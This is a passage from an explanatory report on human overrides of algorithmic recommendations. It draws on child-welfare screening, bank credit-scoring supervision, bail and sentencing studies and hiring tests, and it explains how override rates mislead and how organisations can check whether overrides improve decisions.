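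If the first paper's percentages applied to the 932 flags in the reanalysis, staff would have overridden about 18 wrong flags and 299 right ones. Probably not all of those 299 families needed an investigation, which makes the overrides less alarming. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that staff also have to consider what the caller said, any recent investigation and the resources available, so the county doesn't expect them to follow every score.

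Some recalculated scores may also reflect information that nobody had at the time of the call. For example, the county may identify a different alleged perpetrator as a case develops, which can change the score. The researchers expect such changes to have less effect than the false zeros.

Staff who ignored the score and read only the file could have produced the same pattern. They would have investigated families whose files worried them, whether or not a flag appeared, without noticing that a score was wrong. The errors also weren't random, since Fogliato and colleagues could partly predict their size from a case's other features. The false zeros probably removed more information about families with long records, and a long record may be what persuaded staff to investigate.

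De-Arteaga and colleagues argue that staff did not ignore the tool, because decisions changed as soon as it arrived. Staff had investigated 58% of the cases that would have deserved a flag, and they investigated 71% once they had the tool. But in the reanalysis, staff investigated such cases equally often with and without a visible flag, so the flag alone can't explain the rise. The displayed scores may have contributed, since most were fairly high even where the flag was missing.

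Other changes may have contributed. De-Arteaga and colleagues saw no sign of a policy change at that time, but the county's 2019 evaluation summary lists several that accompanied the tool. Screeners, who had mainly gathered information for supervisors, began to make recommendations. The county also narrowed its rule on home visits before a decision from households with a child under 7 to those with a child under 4. These changes make it hard to know how much attention staff paid to the score.

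### Differences between senior and junior staff

Many of the screeners had learned the job before the tool existed, so they were used to working from the records. Newer colleagues might have been less able to compensate for a wrong score. To test this, Cheng and Chouldechova compared three groups: 11 senior screeners who had handled at least 300 reports both before and after the tool arrived, 16 junior screeners who had started afterwards and handled at least 300, and 49 temporary or occasional screeners.

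Junior screeners' decisions followed the score slightly more closely than senior screeners' did. After adjusting for case details, a one-point higher score was associated with a rise in the chance of an investigation of 1.1 percentage points for junior screeners and 0.8 for senior ones. But junior, senior and temporary screeners did about equally well when the score was too low. Among reports without a flag, those with understated scores were investigated more often than those with correct scores at the same displayed level. The difference was 15 percentage points for junior screeners and 14 for senior and temporary ones.

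Experience working without the tool therefore doesn't seem to have been necessary. However, the junior screeners worked in the same office as the senior ones, and supervisors made the final decisions, so the result may not apply to an office where nobody remembers working without an algorithm.

The study also gives a reason not to use override rates to measure how much individual screeners rely on the tool. Junior screeners' decisions followed the score more closely than senior screeners' did, but junior screeners recommended investigation less often at every score. Among correctly flagged reports, their investigation rate was about 11 percentage points lower, so their override rate was higher, although this difference could be due to chance. A manager who looked only at override rates might wrongly conclude that junior screeners trusted the tool less.

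Screeners may also avoid overrides because of the effort involved. The county's 2024 summary describes interviews by Kawakami and colleagues in which some screeners said they felt pressure to follow the tool or were reluctant to do the extra work needed to disagree with it.

### Colorado and checklist tools

The county's summary also covers two studies of similar algorithms in Colorado but gives no override rate for either. In Larimer County, Grimon and Mills ran a randomised trial of a tool for call screening. The tool halved the gap between Black and white children's investigation rates and reduced the gap in hospital admissions for injuries by 56%. Unlike an override rate, a trial can show what a tool changes, as can a comparison group like the one at Penda's clinics.

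In the other study, Fitzpatrick and colleagues found that staff relied less on the algorithm when they had better information from other sources. An agency's override rate could therefore rise because callers gave more detail, even if neither the algorithm nor the staff's attitude to it changed.

About two-thirds of US states use a version of Structured Decision Making, a risk assessment that workers fill in by hand. Some of its questions call for judgment, so a worker who disagrees with the result may be able to change an answer instead of recording an override, as some Polish counsellors did when profiling job seekers. A low override rate with this kind of assessment would therefore be weaker evidence of agreement than the same rate in Allegheny, where the tool takes its data from existing records.

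The two kinds of tool may also differ in accuracy. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services, which has an interest in the outcome, cites a Californian comparison of an algorithm with the checklist. Of the children the algorithm placed in its highest-risk 7%, 74.9% later entered foster care, compared with 50.3% of an equally large group that the checklist rated highest. If a high-risk rating were correct only when the child later entered foster care, a reviewer with perfect foresight would override about 25% of the algorithm's highest-risk ratings and about 50% of the checklist's.

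### Fair comparisons with other agencies

The fairest comparison is with another agency that uses an algorithm to screen the same kind of discretionary report and also makes investigation the default for the highest scores. Both agencies should count reports rather than children, and leave out reports that the law requires them to investigate and reports about families with open cases. They should also flag a similar share of reports, since staff will usually have less reason to disagree with a tool that flags only the top 5% than with one that flags the top 25%.

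Even then, the agencies may differ in how many families they can investigate. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that Allegheny investigates as many cases as its resources allow. Suppose two counties each flag 100 families a month, but one has the staff to investigate 50 and the other 90. Even if both would like to investigate every family, the first must override at least half of its flags, while the second could override as few as 10%. An agency should therefore also compare overall investigation rates and, ideally, the rates for equally high-risk families before each agency adopted its tool.

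Another agency would also need recent counts from Allegheny County before using the 18% override rate as a benchmark, because that figure dates from a period that began in 2019. The county still uses the tool, but its current public description, Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, gives no override rate.

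## Override rates in credit review

Data protection regulators worry about reviewers who hardly ever override an algorithm, but bank supervisors have mostly worried about reviewers who override too often. In 1997, American examiners were already listing "excessive overrides" among the problems they found at banks. Credit also differs from the fields covered so far because lenders can check some of their overrides, though not all, against whether borrowers repaid or defaulted.

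### High-side and low-side overrides

A credit score condenses an applicant's history and circumstances into a number, usually with higher numbers for safer applicants. The lender chooses a cut-off score, and software recommends approving applicants at or above it and refusing those below. Raising the cut-off reduces losses but turns away more applicants who would have repaid.

A hypothetical lender has a cut-off score of 200. One applicant scores 240, but the loan officer learns that she has just lost her job and refuses her the loan. This is a high-side override because her score was above the cut-off. Another applicant scores 185 because he missed several payments during an illness. He has recovered and can document the illness, so the officer approves him, which is a low-side override.

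The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which supervises many American banks, sorts overrides by reason in its *Risk Management Examination Manual for Credit Card Activities* (2024). Informational overrides rest on facts that the score leaves out, as in both examples. Policy overrides follow the bank's special rules for certain applications, and intuitional overrides rest on the officer's judgment. An officer who makes a policy override is following the bank's rule, so a rate that includes policy overrides overstates how often officers personally disagree with the score.

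The FDIC manual also defines three rates. The high-side rate is the share of applicants above the cut-off whom the lender refuses. The low-side rate is the share of applicants below it whom the lender approves. The overall rate divides all overrides by all applicants. Suppose 10,000 people apply to the lender:

| Score | Applicants | Approved | Refused |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Below 190 | 1,500 | 60 | 1,440 |
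| 190 to 199 | 500 | 240 | 260 |
| 200 to 209 | 500 | 400 | 100 |
| 210 or more | 7,500 | 7,200 | 300 |
| Total | 10,000 | 7,900 | 2,100 |

The high-side rate is 400 out of 8,000, or 5%, and the low-side rate is 300 out of 2,000, or 15%. Overall, officers overrode 700 of 10,000 recommendations, or 7%. But many lenders let software approve the highest scorers without an officer seeing them. If the software approved 6,000 of the 10,000 applicants this way, officers overrode 700 of the 4,000 recommendations they could have changed, or 17.5%.

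Some lenders use a cut-off band instead of a single score. Officers decide every case inside the band, and the lender counts overrides only outside it. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, called this inappropriate in *Credit Scoring Models* (1997) and recommended treating the top of the band as the cut-off. The same 10,000 decisions then give very different rates:

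| Way of counting | Low-side rate | High-side rate | Overall rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single cut-off of 200 | 15% | 5% | 7% |
| Scores of 190 to 209 left out | 4% | 4% | 4% |
| Top of the band (210) as the cut-off | 28% | 4% | 10% |

Leaving the band out hides 640 approvals that depended on an officer's judgment. But a lender could fairly object that the software made no recommendation inside the band, so there was nothing to override. A report should therefore give the band's size and approval rate separately.

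### Why supervisors worry about too many overrides

A lender sets its cut-off to keep losses at an acceptable level, and every low-side approval adds a borrower whom the cut-off excluded. In *Scoring and Modeling*, another chapter of its manual, the FDIC warns that a high volume of overrides is equivalent to having no cut-off score. For example, if officers approved 80% of applicants on both sides of the cut-off, the low-side override rate would be 80%, the high-side rate would be 20%, and meeting the cut-off would not change an applicant's chance of getting a loan.

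Both agencies made an exception for lenders moving to a new scoring system. The FDIC accepts that overrides may rise temporarily until staff have reasonable confidence in the system. The OCC took the same view but wanted banks to phase out overrides they could not show to be effective.

A high override rate can also result from a flawed model. In the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco's *Overrides and Second-Review Process* (2003), Michael LaCour-Little of Wells Fargo Home Mortgage wrote that overrides are most frequent when a score omits important risk factors. A high rate may therefore mean that the lender needs to rebuild the score rather than retrain its loan officers.

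Supervisors have paid some attention to low rates. The FDIC tells examiners to look into very low numbers of policy exceptions, which are approved loans that break the bank's own lending rules. Its concern is that the rules may be too vague for anyone to break, not that officers are inattentive. Stanley Longhofer, an economist who contributed to the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco collection, came closer to the concern about inattention. He thought lenders might be too reluctant to override a refusal, because a full review takes effort and investors may not want to buy a mortgage that the model originally rejected.

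### Which American guidance still applies

On April 17, 2026, the OCC withdrew its 1997 guidance on credit scoring and the main guidance on model risk, from 2011. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) announced the change, which it made jointly with the Federal Reserve and the FDIC. The replacement, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), does not mention overrides. It recommends comparing models' outputs with real outcomes, but the agencies will not criticise a bank merely for failing to follow the guidance. They expect the guidance to matter mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

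The FDIC's credit card manual, whose text dates from March 2007, still appears to be in use. Neither the OCC nor the Federal Reserve listed it among the documents they replaced in April, and the FDIC's *Credit Card Lending* tells examiners to use the manual as their primary reference for credit card banks. The San Francisco collection was commentary and was never binding.

A bank that cites the OCC's 1997 guidance as a current requirement is out of date. The guidance's definitions of high-side and low-side override rates remain useful, and the FDIC manual has the same ones.

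### The 10% rule

Lenders sometimes say that examiners allow overrides of up to 10%, but this seems to be industry lore. A reader asked about it in Compliance Action's *Question & Answer* (1999), a column for bank compliance staff. The reply called the figure "the word on the street" about OCC examiners and said it did not appear in the examination procedures. The columnists suggested that banks audit their overrides at 5% or even less.

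The OCC gave no such number in its guidance. It told banks to set their own maximum rates and noted that a reasonable level depends on the type of loan, whether the score determines the decision or only informs it, and how far the bank has moved towards automation. The FDIC manual sets no percentage either.

The rule is also ambiguous. The invented lender is below 10% by its overall rate, above it by its low-side rate, and exactly on it if the cut-off is the top of the band. A contributor to *Pricing and UW exception management for FL purpose*, a discussion on a bankers' forum, described a bank that used separate limits. During a six-month trial of automated underwriting it allowed 15% low-side and 10% high-side overrides, then cut these to 10% and 5% after comparing the loans' results with its expectations. These limits don't show how often its officers overrode the system. Lenders don't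 seem to publish their actual override rates, so outsiders have no industry average to compare a rate with.

### Unequal treatment of applicants

Supervisors also have reason to look at overrides because officers may grant them more readily to some groups than to others. Suppose 1,000 white and 1,000 Black applicants with similar scores fall below the cut-off, and officers approve 240 of the white applicants and 60 of the Black. The low-side rates are 24% and 6%, but the combined rate is 15%, the same as if officers had approved 150 from each group.

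Dan Immergluck, a researcher who contributed to the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco collection, cites the Deposit Guaranty case, in which the lender favoured non-minority applicants when it made overrides. He also warns that a lender may leave overrides to its mortgage brokers and make few or none itself. An examiner who saw only the lender's log would then find a reassuringly low override rate.

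A gap in override rates between groups is a reason to read the files, because the applicants may differ in ways that the score misses. Under the 1997 guidance, OCC examiners could compare people approved through overrides with protected-group applicants whom the bank had refused at about the same score, and check whether those refused were equally well qualified. They could compare high-side refusals in a similar way. That guidance has been withdrawn, but the Equal Credit Opportunity Act remains in force, so lenders still have a legal reason to make such comparisons themselves.

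### What European guidelines require

European rules on overrides mostly concern how banks grade a borrower's risk, rather than whether they approve a loan. Large banks often use their own models to estimate the probability that a borrower will default, and the estimates help determine how much capital the bank must hold. An override here changes a borrower's risk grade or the information that produces it, so a bank's rate for these overrides is not comparable with a high-side or low-side rate.

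The European Banking Authority (EBA)'s *Guidelines on PD estimation, LGD estimation and the treatment of defaulted exposures* (2017) tell banks to set criteria for overrides and to record who made each one, when and why. Banks must also set a maximum acceptable override rate for each model and act when they exceed it. The EBA does not specify a percentage. It expects banks to improve a model if overrides are numerous.

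Under the EBA's guidelines, banks should limit overrides that lower the estimated risk but should not limit the scale of those that raise it. A bank that applied one ceiling to both kinds could discourage cautious overrides, which the EBA does not want limited.

Banks must also allow for overrides in calibration, the step that matches each risk grade to an actual default rate. Suppose a grade contains 1,000 borrowers. The model placed 900 of them there, and 18 default (2%). Analysts moved the other 100 up from a riskier grade, and 5 default (5%). Calibrating only on the borrowers the model placed there would give a default rate of 2%, but the rate for the whole grade is 2.3%.

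When a bank changes its model or its override policy, it must analyse how the change affects the frequency and scope of overrides. One bank objected that it could not do this before launch because its analysts had not yet overridden the new model. The EBA replied that calibration should generally use past grades as they stood after overrides. If those grades are missing or no longer suitable, the bank should make an adjustment where it can and add a safety margin.

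The guidelines also require banks to compare the model's performance before and after overrides. The bank that raised the objection described one informative pattern. If analysts move borrowers from a grade with an expected default rate of 4% to one with 2%, and 3% of those borrowers default, the analysts were right that the model had overstated the risk, but they lowered their estimate too far.

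### Testing low-side approvals

For ordinary lending decisions, the most useful test compares the default rate of low-side approvals with that of borrowers just above the cut-off, who are the riskiest the lender accepts on score alone. If the low-side approvals default no more often, officers have found acceptable customers whom the cut-off would have excluded.

Suppose the invented lender earns $200 on each loan that a borrower repays and loses $3,000 on each default. It breaks even when 6.25% of borrowers default, since 0.9375 × $200 equals 0.0625 × $3,000. Two years later its loans look like this:

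| Borrowers | Loans | Defaults | Default rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low-side approvals (below 200) | 300 | 18 | 6% |
| Just above the cut-off (200 to 209) | 400 | 24 | 6% |
| 210 or more | 7,200 | 108 | 1.5% |

The low-side approvals did as well as the borrowers just above the cut-off and earned a small profit of $2,400. If the score had predicted an 11% default rate for them, the lender would have expected 33 defaults and a loss of $45,600. The officers seem to have picked the safer applicants from a risky group.

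The same overrides would look bad in a comparison with all other loans, because only 1.7% of the other borrowers defaulted. Compliance Action suggests checking whether loans approved despite a failing score make up a disproportionate share of bad loans, and treats such a share as concrete evidence that the system works and the loan officer doesn't. The invented lender would fail that test, because low-side approvals are 3.8% of its loans and 12% of its defaults. But even well-chosen borrowers near the cut-off will default more often than the average customer, so a disproportionate share doesn't show that the officers chose badly.

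The better comparison has weaknesses too. With 18 defaults among 300 loans, the 95% Wilson interval runs from 3.8% to 9.3%, so the low-side lending might still lose money in the long run. Officers may have given these borrowers smaller loans or asked for collateral, which would make them look safer than they are. Officers also helped select the group just above the cut-off, refusing 100 of its 500 applicants. If they refused the riskiest ones, the low-side approvals are being compared with an unusually safe group.

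Lenders need time and good records for this test. The OCC noted that borrowers' creditworthiness normally takes up to 18 to 24 months to become apparent. The FDIC asks examiners to check whether banks drop or change the codes that mark exception loans. If a bank removed the code from every borrower who had paid reliably for a year, the loans that kept it would look worse than the original group.

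### Finding out about high-side refusals

The lender cannot test its 400 high-side refusals in the same way, because these applicants never got a loan and so have no repayment record with it. This is an instance of selective labels, where outcomes exist only for people who received one of the possible decisions.

Developers of credit scores face a similar gap and usually fill it with assumptions about how refused applicants would have behaved. The FDIC explains that lending to people a bank would otherwise reject, just to improve a model, would cost too much and could do harm. That objection is weaker for high-side refusals, because these applicants passed the cut-off and their scores predict that most of them would repay.

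The lender could therefore approve a small random sample of the refused applications. After officers have made their decisions, a computer randomly picks 100 of the 400 refusals, and the lender gives those applicants its normal terms. The lender should first exclude anyone it cannot lawfully or responsibly lend to, such as an applicant with a false identity, so the results apply only to the remaining kinds of refusal. Officers should not know in advance which refusals the computer will pick, and the staff who manage these loans should treat them like any others.

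If 12 of the 100 borrowers default, the 95% interval for the default rate runs from about 7% to 20%, which is above the break-even rate of 6.25%, so the officers were right to refuse such applicants. The sample would cost the lender $18,400, but at the same default rate, refusing the other 300 applicants saved it about $55,000.

If only 3 default, the sample earns $10,400 and the officers appear to be turning away good customers. But the interval runs from 1% to 8.5%, so the refusals could still have been justified. The lender could repeat the exercise with later applicants. With 12 defaults among 400 loans, the interval would narrow to between 1.7% and 5.2%, and the lender would have good grounds to tell its officers to refuse fewer of these applicants.

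## Checking whether overrides improve decisions

An override improves a decision if the reviewer was right and the algorithm was wrong. This is often hard to check because the override itself prevents anyone from seeing what would have happened without it. A lender can get around this by lending to a random sample of the applicants its officers refused. A court is unlikely to release a random sample of the defendants its judges wanted to jail, so researchers who study bail have had to find other methods.

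### Outcomes that nobody observes

At a bail hearing, a judge decides whether a defendant goes home or waits for trial in jail. The court learns whether he comes back for trial and whether the police arrest him again only if the judge releases him. This is another case of selective labels, because courts see the results when judges override a recommendation to detain but not when they override a recommendation to release.

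Detained defendants may be more likely to offend than released defendants with the same risk score, because judges may have information the algorithm lacks. Suppose 100 defendants have the same score, and the judge detains 20 of them because they threatened a witness, which isn't in the algorithm's data. Of the 80 she releases, 8 offend, or 10%. An analyst who assumes the other 20 would have offended at the same rate will conclude that an algorithm that released all 100 would also have a 10% misconduct rate. But if 10 of the 20 would have offended, the true figure is 18%, and the judge prevented 10 offences rather than 2. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that Stevenson and Doleac made this kind of assumption in their study of sentencing in Virginia.

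Without an assumption about whether detained defendants would have offended if released, researchers can conclude almost nothing about how many bail judges do worse than an algorithm. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, calculated that share under the two most extreme possibilities. It was 98% if none of the detained defendants would have offended and zero if all of them would have.

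### Comparing bail judges with an algorithm

The 62 judges in this study worked in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. For each defendant, they saw a score from 1 to 6 for the risk of arrest for a new crime, and another for the risk of missing a court date. The algorithm recommended detention if the new-crime score was 6, and release otherwise. Over 37,855 cases, the judges overrode 12% of recommendations to release and 54% of recommendations to detain, or 18% overall.

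In these figures, defendants count as released only if they got out of jail before trial. Judges often set money bail, which the algorithm never recommends, and 82% of the high-risk defendants who got out had been given money bail. So if a judge sets the same bail for two high-risk defendants and only one can pay, the one who pays counts as an override and the other as an agreement.

Angelova and colleagues got around selective labels by using how the court assigned cases. The court sat day and night, and judges rotated through the shifts, so the time and place of an arrest largely determined which judge a defendant got. Among defendants arrested at the same time and place, each judge therefore had a similar mix of cases. But some judges released just over 70% of their defendants and others more than 95%.

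A judge who released everyone would have no missing outcomes, so the misconduct rate among her defendants would be the true rate for all defendants, including those whom other judges would detain. No judge in the city released everyone, but several came close. The researchers plotted each judge's release rate against the share of released defendants who missed court or were arrested again, drew a straight line through the points, and extended it to a release rate of 100%. The line gave a misconduct rate of 14.7% for all defendants. They repeated this for defendants below each of a series of risk scores, and estimated 13.8% for the group that the algorithm recommended releasing. These estimates show how much misconduct there would have been if the algorithm had released the safest 70%, 80% or 90% of defendants.

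The last step was to compare each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. A judge who released 80% of defendants was compared with an algorithm that released the 80% with the lowest scores. Matching the release rates matters because a judge may agree with the algorithm about who is riskier but want to release fewer people. She will override many recommendations, but her misconduct rate will be the same as the algorithm's at her release rate. A judge can do better or worse than the algorithm in this comparison only by ranking defendants differently.

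On average, the rate of defendant misconduct was 2.4 percentage points higher under the judges' decisions than under the algorithm's. The researchers estimate that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better. They estimate that 69% did worse than chance, meaning that releasing the same number of defendants by lottery would have led to less misconduct. The 90% estimate also appears in the published version (2025).

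The 90% figure is fairly robust. It stays between 76% and 98% under different statistical methods or when only one kind of misconduct counts. The 69% figure is much less certain. Its standard error is 14 percentage points, and it rises to 92% if the line fitted through the judges is allowed to curve, falls to 41% without an adjustment for when cases were heard, and to 20% if only missed court dates count. The evidence that most judges did worse than the algorithm is therefore stronger than the evidence that most did no better than a coin flip.

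The misconduct rate is also a share of released defendants, so it can be misleading about total harm. Among the people the judges released, it was 15.9%, more than the 14.7% estimated for all defendants. Releasing everyone would therefore have lowered the rate, but it would have raised the share of all defendants who committed misconduct from about 13% to 14.7%.

### Skilled and unskilled judges had similar override rates

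An auditor could not have identified the more skilled judges from their override rates. Angelova and colleagues divided the judges into a more skilled group, which handled about a fifth of the cases, and a less skilled group. The override rate explained only about 1% of the variation in which group a judge belonged to. Both groups overrode recommendations at similar risk scores and for defendants who were similar on all the algorithm's inputs.

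The groups differed in how they used information that the algorithm did not have:

| | More skilled judges | Less skilled judges |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Drop in release rate where the recommendation changes to "detain" | 16 points | 13 points |
| Change in chance of release if the defendant is on parole or probation (known to the algorithm) | −13 points | −15 points |
| Change in chance of release if the defendant lives out of state (not known to the algorithm) | −3 points | −9 points |
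| Change in release rate after a different defendant's arrest for a serious violent crime | No clear change | −6 points |

The less skilled judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which did not predict misconduct particularly well. They also became stricter for a few shifts after hearing the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, even though that person had no connection with the later defendants. The more skilled judges ordered drug treatment or supervision more often and set money bail less often.

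The study doesn't prove that override rates and skill are unrelated. A judge whose override rate was 10 percentage points higher was 14 points less likely to be in the more skilled group, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 47 points less likely to 18 points more likely. With only 62 judges, the study could have missed a moderate relationship. The estimates for individual judges were also too imprecise to identify reliably which ones beat the algorithm, so a court with fewer cases could not use this method to grade its judges.

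### Hiring managers who overrode more made worse hires

*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) found that frequent overrides were a bad sign in hiring. It studied 15 firms that hired people for simple service jobs, similar to data entry or call-centre work. Applicants took an online test that rated them green, yellow or red, from most to least promising. Managers saw the rating but could hire whom they liked. The data covered 445 managers and about 91,000 people hired after the firms introduced the test.

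A manager overrode the test by hiring a yellow applicant over an unhired green one, or a red applicant over an unhired yellow or green one. To allow for differences between groups of applicants, the researchers counted these pairs in each group and divided by the largest number possible for that group. For example, suppose three green and two yellow applicants compete for two jobs, and the manager hires one of each color. The yellow applicant was hired over two unhired green ones, which makes two pairs. Hiring both yellow applicants would have made six pairs, so the override rate is 2/6, or 33%. The average across all groups was 22%.

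The firms cared most about how long workers stayed, because they spent weeks training people and half of those who left did so within 99 days. The researchers compared managers at the same location and found that those with an override rate one standard deviation higher hired people who stayed 6% to 7% less time. They also compared locations before and after the firms introduced the test. The test increased the time workers stayed by about 26% at locations with an average override rate, but by only about 9% where the rate was one standard deviation higher.

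Firms have selective labels too, because they never see how rejected applicants would have performed. But managers sometimes passed over an applicant one month and hired them later. Green and yellow applicants passed over for a red one stayed in the job 14% and 12% longer, respectively, than that red applicant. Greens passed over for a yellow stayed about 4% longer, though that estimate is too uncertain to rule out no difference. If managers had been overriding the test because they had useful information that the test didn't capture, the people they chose first should have stayed longer.

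One weakness is that the data show hires but not job offers. A manager who hired a yellow applicant after every green one turned down the job would appear to have overridden the test. The researchers repeated the analysis using only groups with at least as many green applicants as jobs, where this should happen less often, and got similar results.

### Why the two results are compatible

A hiring manager has a set number of jobs to fill, so choosing a yellow applicant means passing over a green one, and every genuine override is a disagreement about who is better. Judges have no such quota, so a judge who thinks the city jails too many people will override many recommendations to detain. She loses no accuracy in the bail study's comparison if she releases the safest of the high-risk defendants first. Judges' override rates therefore reflect how strict they are as well as how well they predict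 misconduct, which weakens any link between override rates and skill.

Managers who often override the test can also get worse results without being worse at choosing when to do it. Among workers who had left, those rated green had stayed 12 days longer than those rated yellow. If each override shortened a hire's stay by 12 days, a manager who overrode the test for 10% of hires would lose an average of 1.2 days per hire, and one who did so for 30% would lose 3.6 days, even though both were equally bad at spotting exceptions.

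A manager's high override rate therefore gives the firm a reason to check how that manager's hires turned out. The rate alone doesn't justify taking away the manager's discretion, because the 6% to 7% is an average and some frequent overriders may choose well.

### A trial that hid the recommendation at random

Neither study shows how the same people would have decided without an algorithm, but a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, does. The trial tested the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which scores a defendant's risk of missing court, committing a new crime and committing a new violent crime. A formula turns the scores into a recommendation for or against cash bail. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analyses 1,891 cases from the trial, in which chance determined whether the judge saw the scores and recommendation.

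| | Judge did not see the recommendation | Judge saw the recommendation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| Decision agreed with the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| No cash bail, although the PSA recommended it | 57% | 48% |
| Cash bail, although the PSA recommended against it | 15% | 11% |

Decisions in the trial matched the PSA recommendations 70% of the time when the judge could not see them and 75.5% of the time when the judge could, an override rate of 24.5%. Showing the recommendation increased agreement by only 5.6 percentage points, so most of the agreement would have occurred without it. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi mistakenly give the 70% figure as the rate at which judges followed the recommendations.

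The recommendations made no significant difference to the number of errors. An error means releasing without cash bail someone who then offends or misses court, or requiring cash bail from someone who would have done neither. Because of selective labels, we can't count the needless bail decisions, but random assignment lets us compare their number between groups. Suppose each group has 1,000 defendants, and the same unknown number, N, would behave well without bail. If 600 people in the first group are released without bail and behave well, the judge required bail needlessly from N − 600 people. If 580 people in the second group are released without bail and behave well, the judge required bail needlessly from N − 580, which is 20 more than in the first group, whatever N is.

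*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), an earlier analysis of preliminary data from this experiment, also found little overall effect. It found tentative signs that the PSA made the judge more lenient with women and stricter with high-risk men, so a small average effect may combine changes in opposite directions. The 2024 analysis also used interim data, so its results could change. *Triage Score* (2026) uses a newer trial in Utah to make a similar comparison between judges alone, judges with the PSA, and the PSA alone.

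In Dane County, following every recommendation would have caused more errors than leaving the decision to the judge, mainly through needless cash bail. This does not necessarily contradict the bail study, where the algorithm did better than most judges, because the trial did not compare the judge and the PSA at the same rate of cash bail. In cases where the judge saw the recommendation, the PSA recommended cash bail 35% of the time and the judge required it 26% of the time. Only about 5% of defendants were recorded as committing a new violent crime, so even if the PSA had identified all of them, about 30% of defendants would have faced cash bail needlessly by that standard. A judge could therefore have reduced the errors by overriding cash bail recommendations at random. The overrides may have helped because the PSA was too strict, rather than because the judge could tell which defendants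 were safe.

### Following a recommendation to avoid blame

People may also accept a recommendation they would have rejected on the merits, because overriding it could expose them to more blame. If a judge releases a defendant who then commits a violent crime, the public may blame the judge. The judge can share that blame if an official recommendation supported release, but will look worse if the recommendation was to detain.

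*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2024) found evidence of this in Kentucky. Bail judges there already received a prediction of each defendant's risk. In June 2011 they also began to receive a recommendation not to set money bail, but only for defendants below a cut-off risk score. Decisions not to set money bail then became 10 to 15 percentage points more common among low- and moderate-risk defendants, relative to high-risk defendants. For defendants just below the cut-off, the increase was about 50%, although another version of the paper puts it at 30% to 40%. The predictions stayed the same, so the recommendations should have had no effect if judges used the algorithm only for information.

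Albright's explanation is that the recommendation made a mistake less damaging to the judge. The data fit this, but they don't show what judges were thinking, and some may have treated a recommendation from the state legislature as an instruction. Either way, agreement increased although judges had learned nothing new about the defendants. Agreement therefore doesn't prove that a reviewer thinks the algorithm is right. Checking only overrides will miss cases where the reviewer had doubts but agreed because it was safer for them.

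### Aims that the algorithm leaves out

A decision-maker may have good reasons to override an accurate prediction. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call this the "omitted payoff" problem. It is most serious in sentencing, where judges must consider punishment and deterrence as well as the risk of reoffending. In Virginia, Stevenson and Doleac found that judges were more lenient than the algorithm towards some defendants depending on their age, job or marriage. Their simulation suggests that following the algorithm's recommendations to keep people out of prison would have reduced imprisonment and slightly increased reoffending. Whether the judges' overrides were mistakes depends on how one weighs those two effects. But Black defendants received longer sentences than the algorithm's advice implied, and no legitimate aim of sentencing explains a difference based on race.

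Angelova and colleagues chose bail partly to avoid this problem, because the law in the city they studied allowed judges to consider only the risk of misconduct. Judges might still care more about violence than missed court dates. When the researchers weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society, 91% of judges did worse than the algorithm, almost the same share as before. The more accurate judges also tended to have smaller racial gaps in release, so the less accurate judges were not giving up accuracy for fairness. The results were similar for defendants of different races, ages and levels of education, and for more and less serious charges. These checks would not detect a judge who released parents so they could look after their children, which might be humane but would still mean doing worse at the task the law set.

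Hoffman and colleagues considered whether managers were choosing people who would leave sooner but work faster. They had data on output per hour for about a quarter of hires. Managers who overrode the test more did not hire noticeably faster workers, and the estimates rule out all but a very small gain. This is good evidence against that explanation for workers who do one simple task alone, but it would be less convincing for a job where a manager might reasonably look for someone who helps colleagues.

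Ben-Michael and colleagues let the reader decide how bad needless cash bail is compared with a missed offence, and their method shows which weightings of the two would favour the judge and which would favour the PSA. But they count only what a defendant would do if released without cash bail, and leave out the judge's other conditions, such as drug testing. This objection hardly affects Albright's study, which tests whether recommendations change decisions, not whether those decisions were correct. The study does show that algorithms also leave out some aims that judges should not have, such as protecting their own reputations.

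### Blind re-review

Most organisations have neither randomly assigned judges nor thousands of recorded outcomes. The simplest check for them is to have experienced staff decide a random sample of past cases again, without seeing the algorithm's recommendation or the reviewer's decision. This doesn't require knowing what would have happened to people who were refused or detained. The staff can also consider every aim the organisation regards as legitimate, including those the algorithm leaves out.

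As in an audit of the algorithm's error rate, the sample needs both overridden and accepted cases. When only two decisions are possible, overrides improve decisions overall if the assessors agree with the reviewer in more than half of the overridden cases. If the assessors reject the algorithm's recommendation equally often in both groups, the reviewers chose which cases to override no better than chance.

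Suppose three offices each review 2,000 recommendations and override 300 of them, or 15%. Each office then has assessors re-decide 100 overridden cases and 100 accepted ones. The last two columns show the results scaled up to each office's 2,000 cases, assuming the assessors' decisions are correct.

| Office | Assessors rejected the recommendation in overridden cases | Assessors rejected the recommendation in accepted cases | Wrong decisions if reviewers had accepted everything | Wrong decisions after review |
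| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 62 of 100 | 12 of 100 | 390 | 318 |
| B | 20 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 400 | 580 |
| C | 40 of 100 | 5 of 100 | 205 | 265 |

Office A's reviewers are improving decisions. The 95% Wilson interval for the 62% runs from 52% to 71%, so the improvement is unlikely to be luck. The office still needs help with the 204 errors its reviewers missed. Office B's reviewers are overriding at random, and the office needs to find out whether they read the files at all. Office C's reviewers can recognise errors, but they override too readily and make decisions worse overall, so the office should ask for stronger evidence before an override.

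Whoever prepares the files should remove the algorithm's recommendation, the reviewer's name and reasons, and any later letters or appeals that reveal the decision. Reviewers should not know in advance which cases the organisation will check.

Two assessors should decide each case independently, since a single assessor's view may be no better than the reviewer's. They should also be allowed to answer that either decision would be reasonable. An organisation that forces them to choose one will count some defensible overrides as mistakes.

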